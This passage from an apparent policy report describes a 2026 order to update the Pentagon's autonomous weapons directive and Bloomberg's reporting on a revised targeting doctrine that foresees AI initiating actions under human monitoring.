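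On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered an update to the directive to account for AI's growing capabilities. AP describes the order as concerning autonomous weapon systems, so it is unclear whether the new version will cover software that only gives advice. In July, Tan (2026) still argued for an update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, saying that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

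Military systems are moving from giving advice toward initiating action. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text says that a person initiates actions in current systems, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Patriot's automatic mode already works that way. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.
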